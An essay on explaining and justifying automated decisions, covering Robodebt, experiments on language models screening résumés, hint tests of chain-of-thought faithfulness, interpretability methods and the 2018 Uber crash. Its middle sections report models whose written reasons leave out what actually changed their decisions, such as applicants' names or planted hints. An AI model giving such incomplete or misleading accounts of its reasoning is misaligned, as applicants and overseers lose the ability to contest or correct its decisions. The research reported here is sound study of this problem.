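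Victoria Legal Aid's *Written Submissions of the Applicant* (2019), her lawyers' argument to the Federal Court, lists the amounts. The department demanded $2,924.28 plus a penalty of $291.10 for not responding. The alleged debt was $42 more than all the Austudy she had received for the period, because the officer had included a fortnight for which the department had paid her nothing. In September 2018 the department took her entire tax refund of $1,709.87, but she didn't find out until the following January.

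When she contacted the department, it carried out a quality check. By then its instructions required officers to give anyone who asked "a full and thorough explanation of the decision". The reviewer removed the extra fortnight, which reduced the total to $2,754.82, and left the averaging in place. This confirmed that the corrected figure followed from the rule, but nobody had asked whether the rule could prove a debt.

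Amato's lawyers argued that the scheme reversed the burden of proof. The law created a debt "if, and only if" she hadn't been entitled to the money, but the department expected her to prove that she had been. It had legal powers to get her records from her employer but used them only after she sued. In August 2019, with information from her employer and bank, it concluded that she owed nothing.

The government conceded the case shortly before the trial, and Justice Davies made orders with both sides' consent in November 2019. According to The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in federal court*, the orders stated that "no probative material" supported the assumption that Amato had earned the same amount each fortnight. The government also conceded that the penalty and the seizure of her refund were unlawful. Information Age's *Court finds robodebt unlawful* quotes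 the court as calling the conclusion that she owed a debt "irrational, in the requisite legal sense".

### What officials had been told

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that debts based on averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. In 2018 an outside law firm gave the department draft advice that averaging alone could not support a debt, and the department never had the draft finalised.

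The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, recommended that officials who leave legal advice in draft should have to record their reasons. Schneider's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* summarises the Commission's finding that people knew from the start that the scheme was inconsistent with social security law. According to The Daily Aus' *Crude and cruel* (2023), Holmes accused officials of "dishonesty and collusion" to hide this.

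Outsiders also understood the fault. Terry Carney (2019), a law professor who had ruled against such debts as a tribunal member in 2017, wrote that experts had explained three years earlier why Robodebt was "wrong in law and wrong in maths". In Bovens's terms, the tribunal was a forum whose judgments each had consequences for only one debt. The department could cancel that debt and keep averaging for everyone else. The Royal Commission recommended publishing important tribunal rulings and making sure senior officials see them.

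The department claimed more than $1.7 billion in unlawful debts. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt* reports that in 2020 the government settled a class action covering 400,000 people for more than $720 million in unlawfully claimed debts, $400 million in unlawful demands and $112 million in compensation. It also reports that the inquiry found the scheme led to at least three known suicides.

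After the inquiry uncovered new evidence, the claimants went back to court. On 23 June 2026 Justice Jonathan Beach approved a further settlement of $548.5 million, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). About 125,000 people will share $475 million of it, an average of $3,800 each. Payouts and refunds have now cost the government more than $2.4 billion. Caulfield's *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (2026) reports that the company that financed the lawsuit has appealed over its own share. In September, AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* described a planned law to exempt the compensation from tax and from the income tests for benefits.

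### Justifying the rule

Gillis and Simons (2019), in *Explanation < Justification*, argue that people who want to hold institutions to account have paid too much attention to explaining models. They imagine a driver who asks why she crashed after her wheel came off soon after a service. A report on the forces acting on the wheel hub could be true but no use to her, because she wants the company that serviced the car to justify why the wheel came off. They say institutions should likewise justify their choice of rules, and should do so to regulators with real powers, because isolated individuals rarely have the information or expertise to judge the justification.

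They write mainly about machine learning in private companies, but Robodebt supports their main point. The department could explain Amato's debt to the cent, but it couldn't give a good reason for using a year's income to decide what she had earned in a fortnight.

The case gives less support to their preference for regulators. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme in 2017 and did not stop it. The government stopped using averaging as the sole basis for debts only when one recipient, with free legal help, was about to take it to trial. Regulators also depend on what institutions tell them, and the Royal Commission recommended legally requiring departments to help with the Ombudsman's investigations.

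Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, also wants governments to justify whole systems by standards that the public sets politically. She objects to counterfactual explanations because they accept the system's terms and make the outcome the individual's responsibility. The casual worker in the example could be told that if she had earned $3,900 or less that year, her average would have been no more than $150 a fortnight and the department would have claimed nothing. This is true, but it suggests that her earnings were the problem. Telling her that payslips would cancel the debt is more useful, but she would still have to disprove a claim that the department had no evidence for.

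### Who decided, and on what evidence

Lazar thinks the public is owed an explanation of systems like COMPAS. He doesn't accept a justification as a substitute, because citizens also need to know how officials reached a decision and whether they had the authority to make it. He wants explanations to identify the rule that officials applied, the evidence they used, and what each person contributed to the result. He uses Robodebt as an example of a system that applied a rule it should not have applied.

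Nobody could have learned from the program who had received which legal advice, or why the scheme continued. Finding out required an inquiry with access to internal documents. This knowledge is also causal, but it concerns the conduct of officials, and the public needs it to decide who should face consequences.

Lazar also warns that authorities may rely on a correlation when they need a causal claim, for instance when deciding whether something was a person's fault. The penalties are a clear example, since they required a finding that the recipient had failed in a duty to provide information. In a passage reproduced by Self-Employed Australia, the Royal Commission describes internal legal advice that seemed to assume that, if averaging produced a debt, the recipient must have failed to report a change in income, which the Commission called "an extraordinary assumption". Amato received a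 penalty for ignoring letters that had gone to her old address.

### Judging the system by its results

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, doubts that people can have the explanations they want. She accepts that an explanation should identify factors that made a difference to the decision. But someone who wants to know whether a refusal was fair often needs to know the reasons a factor counted. With a complex program, people may be unable to identify even the factors, and in her view it makes no more sense to ask a program for its reasons than to ask a cloud why it rained. The company that uses the program has reasons, but often keeps them secret. She therefore proposes judging automated decisions by their effects on people. A system that consistently favours the rich, for example, would be objectionable for that reason alone.

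Her worry about complexity doesn't apply to Robodebt, and she accepts that simple systems may be explainable. Her proposal could still have helped. If an auditor had obtained payslips for 24 of the 240 people flagged in the invented example, the auditor would have found that about 19 had not under-reported their income. A few weeks of such checks in 2015 could have exposed the problem without any legal argument.

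The auditor would still have needed to choose the right outcome to measure. If the auditor had measured the money claimed, every false debt would have made the scheme look better. Complaints would also have been a poor guide, because people who never received their letters couldn't complain, and people who had thrown away old payslips couldn't easily prove their case.

Checking outcomes also can't show whether the department was entitled to make a particular claim. The neighbour in the example did owe $5,525, so such a check would count her debt as correct. But when the officer raised it, the department had no more evidence against her than against the casual worker. In Amato's case the court objected to the lack of evidence, and that objection would apply equally to a debt that happened to be right.

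### Why justification still needs a true explanation

The department could have given a reasonable-sounding justification, such as "we compare what people tell us with official tax records." Its letters told people that it "may apply the employment dates and income from the ATO to your record" (the ATO is the tax office). Nobody could tell from that sentence alone that an officer might replace their fortnightly reports with an average for the year.

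The fault is clear once the explanation includes the facts that the tax records cover a whole year and that the department assumed equal pay in every fortnight. A forum needs this faithful explanation before it can judge the justification. Otherwise, it may approve reasons for a procedure that nobody followed. Gillis and Simons agree that justification requires explanation, but they object to explanations at the wrong level. Robodebt can be explained at the right level in one sentence.

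Babic and colleagues hold that a decision can be justified regardless of what produced it. That could be true of the neighbour's debt if the department later obtained her payslips, which would establish the debt independently of the average. It couldn't be true of debts for which the department had only the average. A reviewer has to know what the officer relied on in order to tell these two situations apart.

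The Royal Commission recommended that departments explain automated decisions in plain language and make their rules available to independent experts, and that the government consider giving a public body the power to audit such systems. These are good proposals, but critics had already explained what was wrong with averaging by early 2017, and the department kept using it for almost three more years. Another recommendation, on budget measures, addresses the original mistake more directly. It would require officials to document the basis for their assumptions and the sources of their data before a scheme begins. Officials would have struggled to find a source for Robodebt's assumption that people on benefits earn the same amount every fortnight.

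## Language models that screen job applicants: stated reasons and actual causes

A language model that screens job applicants can write a sensible reason for every rejection, but nobody knows what rule, if any, its decisions follow. The officials behind Robodebt had nearly the opposite problem, because they could state their rule exactly but had no good reason for it. In experiments since 2025, changing only the name and pronouns on a résumé has sometimes changed a model's decision, and most models' written reasons have not mentioned that influence.

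### How a model ranks applicants and writes reasons

A language model is a neural network that developers train on text to predict the next word. To screen an applicant, the employer's software sends the model the job description, the résumé and an instruction, such as to answer yes or no. The model calculates how likely each next word is, and the software picks one, usually with some randomness. If "yes" has a probability of 30% and "no" has 70%, the software will probably pick "no". To rank applicants, the software can sort them by the probability of "yes" or ask the model to score each one.

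The model writes both its decision and its reasons word by word, and each word depends on all the text before it. If the software asks for the decision first, the reasons can't have caused it, because the model writes them afterwards, as a continuation of text that already contains the decision. If the software asks for the reasons first, which researchers call chain of thought, they can affect the decision. But the applicant's name is still in the text, and it can affect the decision directly as well as which reasons the model writes.

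The stated reasons are still worth reading because an employer can test them. If the stated reason is a lack of cloud computing experience, the employer can add some to a copy of the résumé and run it again. Until someone does this, the reason is only a causal hypothesis. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) applies the same standard to models' statements about what would have changed their answers. If such a statement is faithful, making the change should reverse the result. Models have not been good at identifying these changes. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which the changes that models proposed were either needlessly large or too small.

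### One résumé, two names

Social scientists have long tested employers by sending them identical résumés under different names. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which does the same with ChatGPT, takes its method from a well-known American study, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) used just over 110 real résumés from people in information technology. They gave each résumé names and pronouns that suggested a Black or white man or woman, and changed nothing else. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate, in one of four wordings.

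With short, simple prompts, four openly available models treated the groups almost equally. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, the gap in one model, Mistral Small, rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black applicants. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking for brief reasons before the decision removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told the model to accept only the top tenth of applicants.

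The largest gaps were about 12 points, and they always favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's page was the cause, but the gaps stayed about the same when they deleted it.

They then searched the written reasons for mentions of race or sex, by keyword and with GPT-4o, and found none. They also looked at the longer reasoning that Claude Sonnet 4 can produce before it answers. In one setting, where the gaps were 10 to 11 points, the decision on 63 résumés changed with the name and pronouns, and none of the reasoning mentioned this.

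In one pair of texts published in full, Claude accepted a résumé under the name Tamika Williams and rejected the same résumé under the name Todd Baker. In both texts, Claude praised the applicant's long experience and engineering degree but raised concerns about the résumé's format, a career spent in government and the military, and a lack of modern technology. Claude wrote that Williams's core skills were transferable but concluded that Baker might not be in the top tier.

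These weaknesses were the same in both files, so they can't explain why the results differed, but they may still have mattered. Perhaps Claude would have accepted Baker if he had listed some cloud experience, and perhaps it would also have accepted him under the other name. If both are true, the stated reasons were incomplete rather than false. The remark about the top tier is harder to defend, because the model read only one résumé and hadn't compared Baker with anyone.

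A single pair like this proves little, because a model that picks words partly at random can accept and reject the same file on different runs. Suppose, with invented figures, that an auditor runs 1,000 résumés under two names. The model accepts 90 of them only under the Black-associated name and 20 only under the white-associated one, a gap of 7 percentage points in acceptance rates. If chance produced the 20, it probably produced about 20 of the 90 as well, which leaves about 70 where the name made the difference. The chance that the name made the difference for any one of the 90 is then roughly 78%. The auditor would have to run a particular applicant's file many times under each name to find out more about that applicant.

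### Tests in 2026

Arcuschin and colleagues repeated the experiment on the same résumés with seven models. Their software read some of the résumés, proposed factors that might affect the decisions, and wrote pairs of résumés that differed in only one factor. It reported a factor as a hidden influence if that factor significantly shifted the decisions but the model cited it in at most 30% of the responses where the decision changed.

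Five of the seven models had a hidden preference for women, and five favored applicants with Black-associated names. The effects were 3 to 5 points, smaller than in the earlier study. Arcuschin and colleagues point out that their models always reasoned before deciding, which tends to shrink the gap, and that their strict statistical tests miss small effects. They found similar influences on loan decisions. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 points more often when a sentence in the file identified them as members of a minority religion. In one pair of files, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one file and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

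Grok 4.1 Fast's responses were more open. For one factor related to race, 67.5% of them mentioned the factor, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's. But some of Grok's loan decisions described the applicant's background as irrelevant. Such a statement would be unfaithful if the background had changed the result, even though it mentions the factor.

These models all date from 2025, and employers can now buy newer ones. Since the gaps changed even with the wording of the prompt, an employer would need to repeat the test with its own model and instructions.

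In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) tested 29 models on 177 occupations, using profiles that stated each applicant's sex, race and any disability. Models that developers had trained to follow instructions chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and Black applicants 8% more often than white ones. They chose disabled applicants 6% less often than others. These percentages are relative, so a model that chose 20 in 100 men would choose about 23 in 100 women.

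In earlier experiments with human employers, Black applicants got 32% fewer positive responses than equally qualified white applicants, and disabled applicants got 41% fewer. An employer might therefore reduce some kinds of discrimination by switching to a model, but that wouldn't help it justify a rejection that depended on an applicant's disability or sex.

To find where in training these effects arise, the researchers also compared ten models before and after post-training, the stage at which developers teach a model how to respond to people. The advantage for women grew by 396% and the penalty for disability by 152%. But the weight the models gave to qualifications also grew, by 235% to 352%, because the earlier versions had hardly responded to anything in a profile. Much of the increase in the effects of sex and race may therefore have come from the models starting to respond to profiles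 at all.

Wang and colleagues link the penalty for disability to the training data. In the data for one model, Olmo 3, they found fewer texts supporting equality for disabled people than for women or racial minorities. The link is plausible, but verifying it would require adding such texts, retraining the model and repeating the hiring test.

### Hints, sums and changed instructions

Researchers have also tested whether a model's written reasoning mentions what caused its answer. They ask the model a multiple-choice question with a known answer, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours it. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

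Anthropic, which develops Claude, ran such tests in 2025. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Young then ran a similar test on 12 openly available models and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose to 74.8%, which Young suggests was due to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement, and possibly changes to the model. The rates depend heavily on the counting method, since one method gave 69.7% for all the models together and another gave 82.6% for the same responses.

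A rough keyword search found a larger difference between the reasoning and the final answer. The reasoning mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of cases, but the answer shown to the user mentioned it in only about 28.6%. Young suggests that the models suppress the information. The answers may also leave out most of the reasoning because answers to multiple-choice questions are short. Either way, an employer that reads or passes on only the final answer could miss an influence that the reasoning mentioned.

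It may also be easier for a model to acknowledge a hint than the effect of a name, because a hint is a conspicuous sentence that gives the model an answer, whereas a name appears on every résumé. An employer therefore can't infer from the rates in hint tests how often the reasons given for its own rejections are complete.

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports a clear mismatch between how one of the company's models added 36 and 59 and how the model explained its method. One part of the calculation estimated the size of the total, while another worked out the last digit. A total of roughly 92 that ends in 5, for example, must be 95. But when asked how it had found the answer, the model described the method children learn at school, adding the last digits and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from people's written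 explanations but had to develop its own way of doing them.

The school method is a good justification for 95, because anyone can follow it and get the same result, but it doesn't accurately describe how the model got there. This hardly matters for a sum. But no comparable calculation can show that Todd Baker didn't deserve an interview, so an employer can't use a plausible explanation to confirm that the decision was right.

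A model's instructions and training can also change the reasons it gives. Nguyen and colleagues trained versions of three models on everyday moral rules or on selfish reversals of those rules, then gave them dilemmas about secrets and favouritism. People read 20 reasons from one selfishly trained model and classified 17 as appealing mainly to self-interest. When that model was also given an instruction favouring honesty and fairness, all 20 reasons appealed to moral principles. The reverse instruction made the original model, without the extra training, give self-interested reasons in 17 of 20 cases.

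The experiment didn't test whether the stated reasons produced the choices, but it suggests that an employer could change the kind of reasons applicants receive by editing an instruction the applicants never see. Nguyen and colleagues also warn that consistent reasons for a harmful choice are harder to contest than muddled ones. They still want auditors to treat such reasons as an account, because a forum judges the explanation an actor offers and can't observe the actor's internal processes. The Robodebt letters show the danger of examining only the stated reasons.

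### Changing the model from inside

Changing the name on a résumé shows that the name affects the model's decision, but not how it does so inside the model. To study that, researchers change the model's internal states. As a model processes a résumé, it represents each word as a list of thousands of numbers and updates these lists in dozens of steps called layers. Some features of a text, such as whether it seems to describe a man or a woman, correspond roughly to a weighted sum of those numbers, called a "direction".

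Karvonen and Marks looked for such directions in four open models. They averaged the internal states for texts about Black people and for texts about white people, and took the difference as the direction for race. They did the same for sex. Then, while the model read a résumé, they moved each state to the midpoint between the two groups:

*v′* = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*) *u*

Here *v* is the original state, *u* is the direction, *v* · *u* is the state's position along it, and *b* is the midpoint. If texts about Black people have an average position of 6 and texts about white people have an average position of 2, every state's position becomes 4, and the rest of the state doesn't change.

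After this edit, the gaps were usually below 1 point and always below 2.5. The edit also worked when the only clue to an applicant's race was membership of a historically Black college's alumni network. The directions came from a separate set of invented texts about people, so they probably don't just reflect a quirk of the résumés. These results are good evidence that race and sex affected decisions through these directions in the four open models. Karvonen and Marks couldn't try the edit on the commercial models, because their internal states are not public.

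The edit may also have done more than remove the gap. For one model, Gemma 3 12B, the share of applicants accepted in a realistic setting rose from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to correcting bias. But closing even a 12-point race gap by raising white applicants' acceptance rate to that of Black applicants would add only about 6 points to the average, so something else probably changed too.

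Another method locates the effect more precisely by copying one state at a time. Jesse Vig and colleagues used a version of it to study gender bias in language models in 2020. For hiring, the test could go as follows:

1. Prepare two résumés that differ only in the name. Choose names that the model splits into the same number of pieces, so that every later word has the same position in both files.
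2. Run résumé A and save its internal states.
3. Run résumé B and record how strongly the model favours "yes".
4. Run B again, but at one layer and one word replace its state with the state saved from A. Let the model calculate everything after that as usual.
5. See how far the result moves towards A's, then repeat with other layers, words and names.

Suppose the model gives A a 60% chance of "yes" and B a 40% chance, which in log odds is about +0.4 and −0.4. After the copy, B's chance is 55%, or +0.2. The copied state has then restored

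(0.2 − (−0.4)) / (0.4 − (−0.4)) = 75%

of the difference between the two runs. As a comparison, the researcher should copy the same state from a résumé whose name suggests the same race and sex as B's. If this also moves the result by 0.6, the effect has little to do with race or sex.

Researchers at Anthropic used a related intervention on a model answering a geography question. They asked it for the capital of the state that contains Dallas and found an internal representation of Texas as it worked. When they replaced that representation with one of California, the model's answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

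If copying a state changes the ranking, something in that state can influence the result, but the change doesn't show what it is. A name may suggest race, but also age, class or religion, or it may simply be rare. If the ranking doesn't change, the test is also inconclusive, because the model may carry the same information by another route. And if one state restores 75% of the difference, others may be able to as well, so researchers shouldn't add such percentages as if they were shares of a whole.

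### Why several internal accounts can pass

An artificial edit can even create an effect that doesn't exist in normal use. This can happen when researchers replace only one direction within a state, a problem that Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda described in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023).

Suppose a program stores two numbers for each applicant. The first is 1 for one name and −1 for the other, but no later step uses it. The second affects the decision but is 0 for both names. A researcher notices that the sum of the two numbers depends on the name, and decides to change it from −1 to 1. The smallest edit that does this adds 1 to each number:

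| | First number (unused) | Second number (affects the decision) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Résumé A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Résumé B | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Résumé B after the edit | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The second number is now 1, which never happens when the program reads a real résumé, and the decision changes. The name doesn't normally affect decisions through this sum, but the researcher might conclude that it does. Copying both numbers in full from A would have revealed the mistake, because the second number would have stayed at 0.

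A more general problem is that different accounts of a network can fit the same evidence. Statisticians call an explanation identifiable if the evidence and assumptions allow no other. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Maxime Méloux and colleagues trained networks on logical tasks, such as answering yes when exactly one of two inputs is on. The networks were small enough for the researchers to check every candidate explanation. They found that several parts of a network could each reproduce its behaviour, that each part could have several interpretations, and that more than one algorithm could pass the usual tests based on interventions.

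A hiring test could leave the same kind of doubt. One researcher might say that an internal state records that the applicant is probably Black, while another says it records that the name is unusual among programmers. If every Black-associated name in the test is also unusual among programmers, copying the state will have the effect that both researchers predict. Neither account is a verified causal claim until the researchers separate the two, which would require names that are unusual among programmers but not associated with Black people, and Black-associated names that are common among programmers.

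This doesn't weaken the finding that changing the name changed the decision, because that test compares complete runs of the model and requires no theory of its internal states. The uncertainty is about the mechanism, which is the third level in the earlier table.

Tracing the mechanism is also slow and incomplete. Anthropic says that its method captures only a fraction of the model's calculation even for short prompts, and that people need several hours to understand the results for a prompt of a few dozen words. A résumé and job description together can easily contain a thousand words.

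### People also explain choices by guessing

People's accounts of their own choices have a similar weakness. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe an experiment in which shoppers were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When the researchers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position. When they asked directly about position, almost everyone denied that it had any effect.

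In another of their experiments, students read the file of a woman applying for a job at a crisis centre. The researchers varied several facts, including whether she was attractive, had excellent grades or had spilled coffee during her interview. The students rated her on several qualities and said how much each fact had influenced their ratings. They were right about what had affected their ratings of her intelligence, but mostly wrong about the other qualities. Their answers closely matched those of people who had never seen the file and only guessed how such facts would influence someone.

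Nisbett and Wilson concluded that when people explain a choice, they often rely on a widely shared theory of what would plausibly cause it. Their explanation is correct when the plausible cause happens to be the real one, as it was for the effect of grades on judgments of intelligence.

The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that this was too pessimistic, because people can report fairly reliably what they are attending to while they work on a problem, even if they are poor at explaining causes afterwards. In the hiring tests, the models' reasoning wasn't similarly reliable when it came before the decision, since much of the reasoning that left out race and sex came first.

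An employer could apply the comparison with outsiders by giving a second model the résumé, stating that the applicant didn't get an interview, and asking for likely reasons. If the two models give much the same reasons, the first model's explanation probably adds little about how this decision came about.

### Should machines meet a higher standard?

Some researchers think it unfair to demand fuller explanations from machines than from people. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and colleagues argue that critics of opaque software overestimate how transparent people are, a point that London also made about doctors. People justify their actions by citing beliefs and goals, and nobody asks them to explain what their neurons did. Zerilli and colleagues think explanations of software should take a similar form and needn't describe its inner workings.

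Finale Doshi-Velez, Mason Kortz and colleagues reach a similar conclusion on legal grounds in *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017). They propose that, for now, AI systems should have to explain their decisions whenever the law would require a person to. They accept that the right standard may change, since people and software differ in what they can easily explain. A person can often reconstruct reasons when asked, whereas a company may have to plan ahead to get an explanation from software.

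In *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making* (2022), Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend a double standard. They argue that in some situations, such as automated transport, people need more from an algorithm than the kind of explanation they accept from each other.

Zerilli and colleagues are right that an applicant rarely needs to know about a model's layers and directions. But the hiring experiments count against accepting a model's reasons on the same terms as a colleague's. If a recruiter says she rejected Baker because he lacked modern experience, others can question her, check whom else she rejected, and hold her responsible if she misled them. A model can also answer further questions, but it generates those answers in the same way as its original reasons, and it can't be held responsible as a recruiter can.

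A model is also easier to test than a recruiter. A tester can have it reread a résumé under another name in seconds, but can't make a recruiter forget the first reading. It seems reasonable to expect this check for models because it is quick and informative, even if it is impossible for people. This holds models to a higher standard of testing, but it doesn't require a complete account of the mechanism.

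Scale is another reason to expect more. Wang and colleagues note that discrimination by human employers is concentrated in a minority of firms, whereas they found the same patterns in models from every vendor they tested. An applicant rejected by one biased recruiter can apply elsewhere, but if most employers use similar models, she may face the same bias each time.

### What an employer can truthfully say about one rejection

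Suppose an employer in the European Union rejects an applicant because a model gave her a low score, and nobody looked at her file. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruiting without human involvement as an example of automated decision-making. The applicant could therefore ask for an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, as CK could for her credit score. If nobody has checked the reasons the model wrote, they are a poor basis for the employer's answer.

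New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. Such an audit can show that a tool favours one group on average, but not whether a particular applicant's name affected her rejection.

The employer also can't leave the explaining to the software. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) warn in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* that systems which explain decisions afterwards can seem to deserve the blame themselves, and that this obscures their developers' responsibility. In Bovens's terms, the employer is still the actor, because it chose the model, wrote or approved the instructions, and decided that a low score would mean no interview.

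What it can say depends on what it has done:

| What the employer did | What it can truthfully tell the applicant |
|---|---|
| Kept the model's text | "The program recommended against an interview and produced these reasons. We have not tested whether they affected the recommendation." |
| Reran her file with two years of cloud experience added | "The program recommended an interview in 70% of runs with this experience, and in 30% without it." |
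| Reran her file many times under different names | "We found no difference larger than 2 percentage points between the groups of names we tried." |
| Had a recruiter check the job's requirements | "The job requires a licence, and your application does not show that you have one." |

The statement about cloud experience is a verified causal claim about the program if the employer changed nothing else in the file. Like the counterfactual explanations for credit, it doesn't imply that the job requires cloud experience or that nothing else would have helped. If the program ranks applicants for 20 interviews, the result also depends on the other files, so the employer should rerun the whole ranking before stating what would have got her onto the list.

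Checking the statement about names requires many runs. If the program recommends an interview in 30% of runs, the rates for two names could easily differ by 12 points by chance with 100 runs each. With 1,000 runs each, chance differences of up to 4 points would still be common, and the hidden effects in the 2026 tests were only 3 to 5 points. About 5,000 runs for each group of names would reduce the margin to roughly 2 points. The employer should use many names so that the result doesn't depend on the associations of one or two. It should run these checks itself or hire someone independent. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites research in which vendors of hiring tools often couldn't support their claims about reducing bias.

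The statement about the licence is different because it doesn't rely on the model. If the job requires a licence and the applicant has none, the employer has a justification that she and a court can check. But if the program rejected her for some other reason and the recruiter noticed the missing licence only after she complained, the employer should say so. Otherwise it would be presenting a justification for the decision as its cause.

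Most rejections are less clear-cut. Many applicants meet the requirements, and an employer with 20 interviews to offer has to turn some of them away. The employer can honestly say that it used a program to choose, what information the program received, and which factors changed the result in its tests. It shouldn't say that the applicants it chose were stronger if the program scored each résumé separately and nobody compared them.

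As with old SCHUFA scores, nobody can check this later unless the employer has kept the applicant's file, the exact instructions and settings, and access to the same version of the model. The supplier may have withdrawn that version by the time the applicant asks.

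## The 2018 Uber test-car crash: how investigators establish a cause

After a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona, investigators spent 20 months establishing what the car's software had registered at each moment, why it hadn't braked, and which changes would probably have saved her. By contrast, an employer that screens applicants with a language model can rarely say what produced a particular rejection.

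Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe on the evening of 18 March 2018 when a Volvo XC90 hit her at 39 mph. Uber's experimental driving system was controlling the car. An Uber employee, the operator, sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated the crash. The NTSB finds the probable causes of accidents and recommends ways to prevent more, but it doesn't assign fault. The law bars people from using its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

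### The last six seconds

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash largely from the driving system's own log. The system detected objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It classified each object as a vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or "other", then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and a goal typical of its class. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. The system assigned no goal to an "other" object, so it treated the object as stationary.

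Whenever an object's class changed, the system stopped using its earlier positions. This happened to Herzberg again and again:

| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary and along the next lane, alternating |
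| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors tracked her the whole time as she walked roughly 30 feet across the road. Two of her positions would have been enough to show that she was heading for the car's lane. But each time the system changed her class, it had only one position, which gives no direction. When a class lasted long enough to build up a history, the system predicted that she would move along the road instead of across it, because it assumed she had the typical goal of a vehicle or bicycle.

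The system never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it would not have assigned her the goal of crossing the road, because Uber hadn't designed it to expect people to cross away from a crosswalk. It could have predicted her path only from her movement, which would have required it to keep classifying her as a pedestrian.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around the pedestrian. At 1.2 seconds, this was no longer possible, and the system registered an emergency. It then held back its braking for one second, a delay that Uber called "action suppression". Uber had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During that second, the system checked the hazard and the operator could take over, but nothing alerted the operator that the delay had begun.

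After the delay, the system would brake hard only if braking within set limits could prevent the collision. Uber hadn't designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact. Braking within those limits couldn't prevent the collision, so the system sounded an alarm 0.2 seconds before impact and started to plan a gradual slowdown.

The operator looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up again about one second before it. She turned the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards.

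### From the evidence to a probable cause

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It also found that Uber contributed to the crash by assessing risks inadequately, supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about automation complacency, people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. The NTSB traced all three failings to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona transportation department's weak oversight of testing.

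The operator told investigators that her phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet, which was part of her job. Her explanation was plausible, like the reasons that hiring models write, but the tablet's log showed that she hadn't touched it for the last 19 minutes. Streaming records showed that her account had played a television show during the whole drive. A camera facing her showed that she had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. The camera couldn't see the phone, so the finding that she was using it depends on combining these records, but they are consistent with each other and contradict her explanation.

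The investigators also had to find out whether her distraction made a difference. Four days after the crash, a police officer drove the same car slowly towards the site at night while a colleague in dark clothes stood there with a bicycle. The officer could see the colleague from 637 feet away. The investigators then calculated that an attentive driver coming out of the bend 3.9 seconds before impact could have stopped in time by braking fully within the next 1.9 seconds. They concluded that an attentive operator would likely have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

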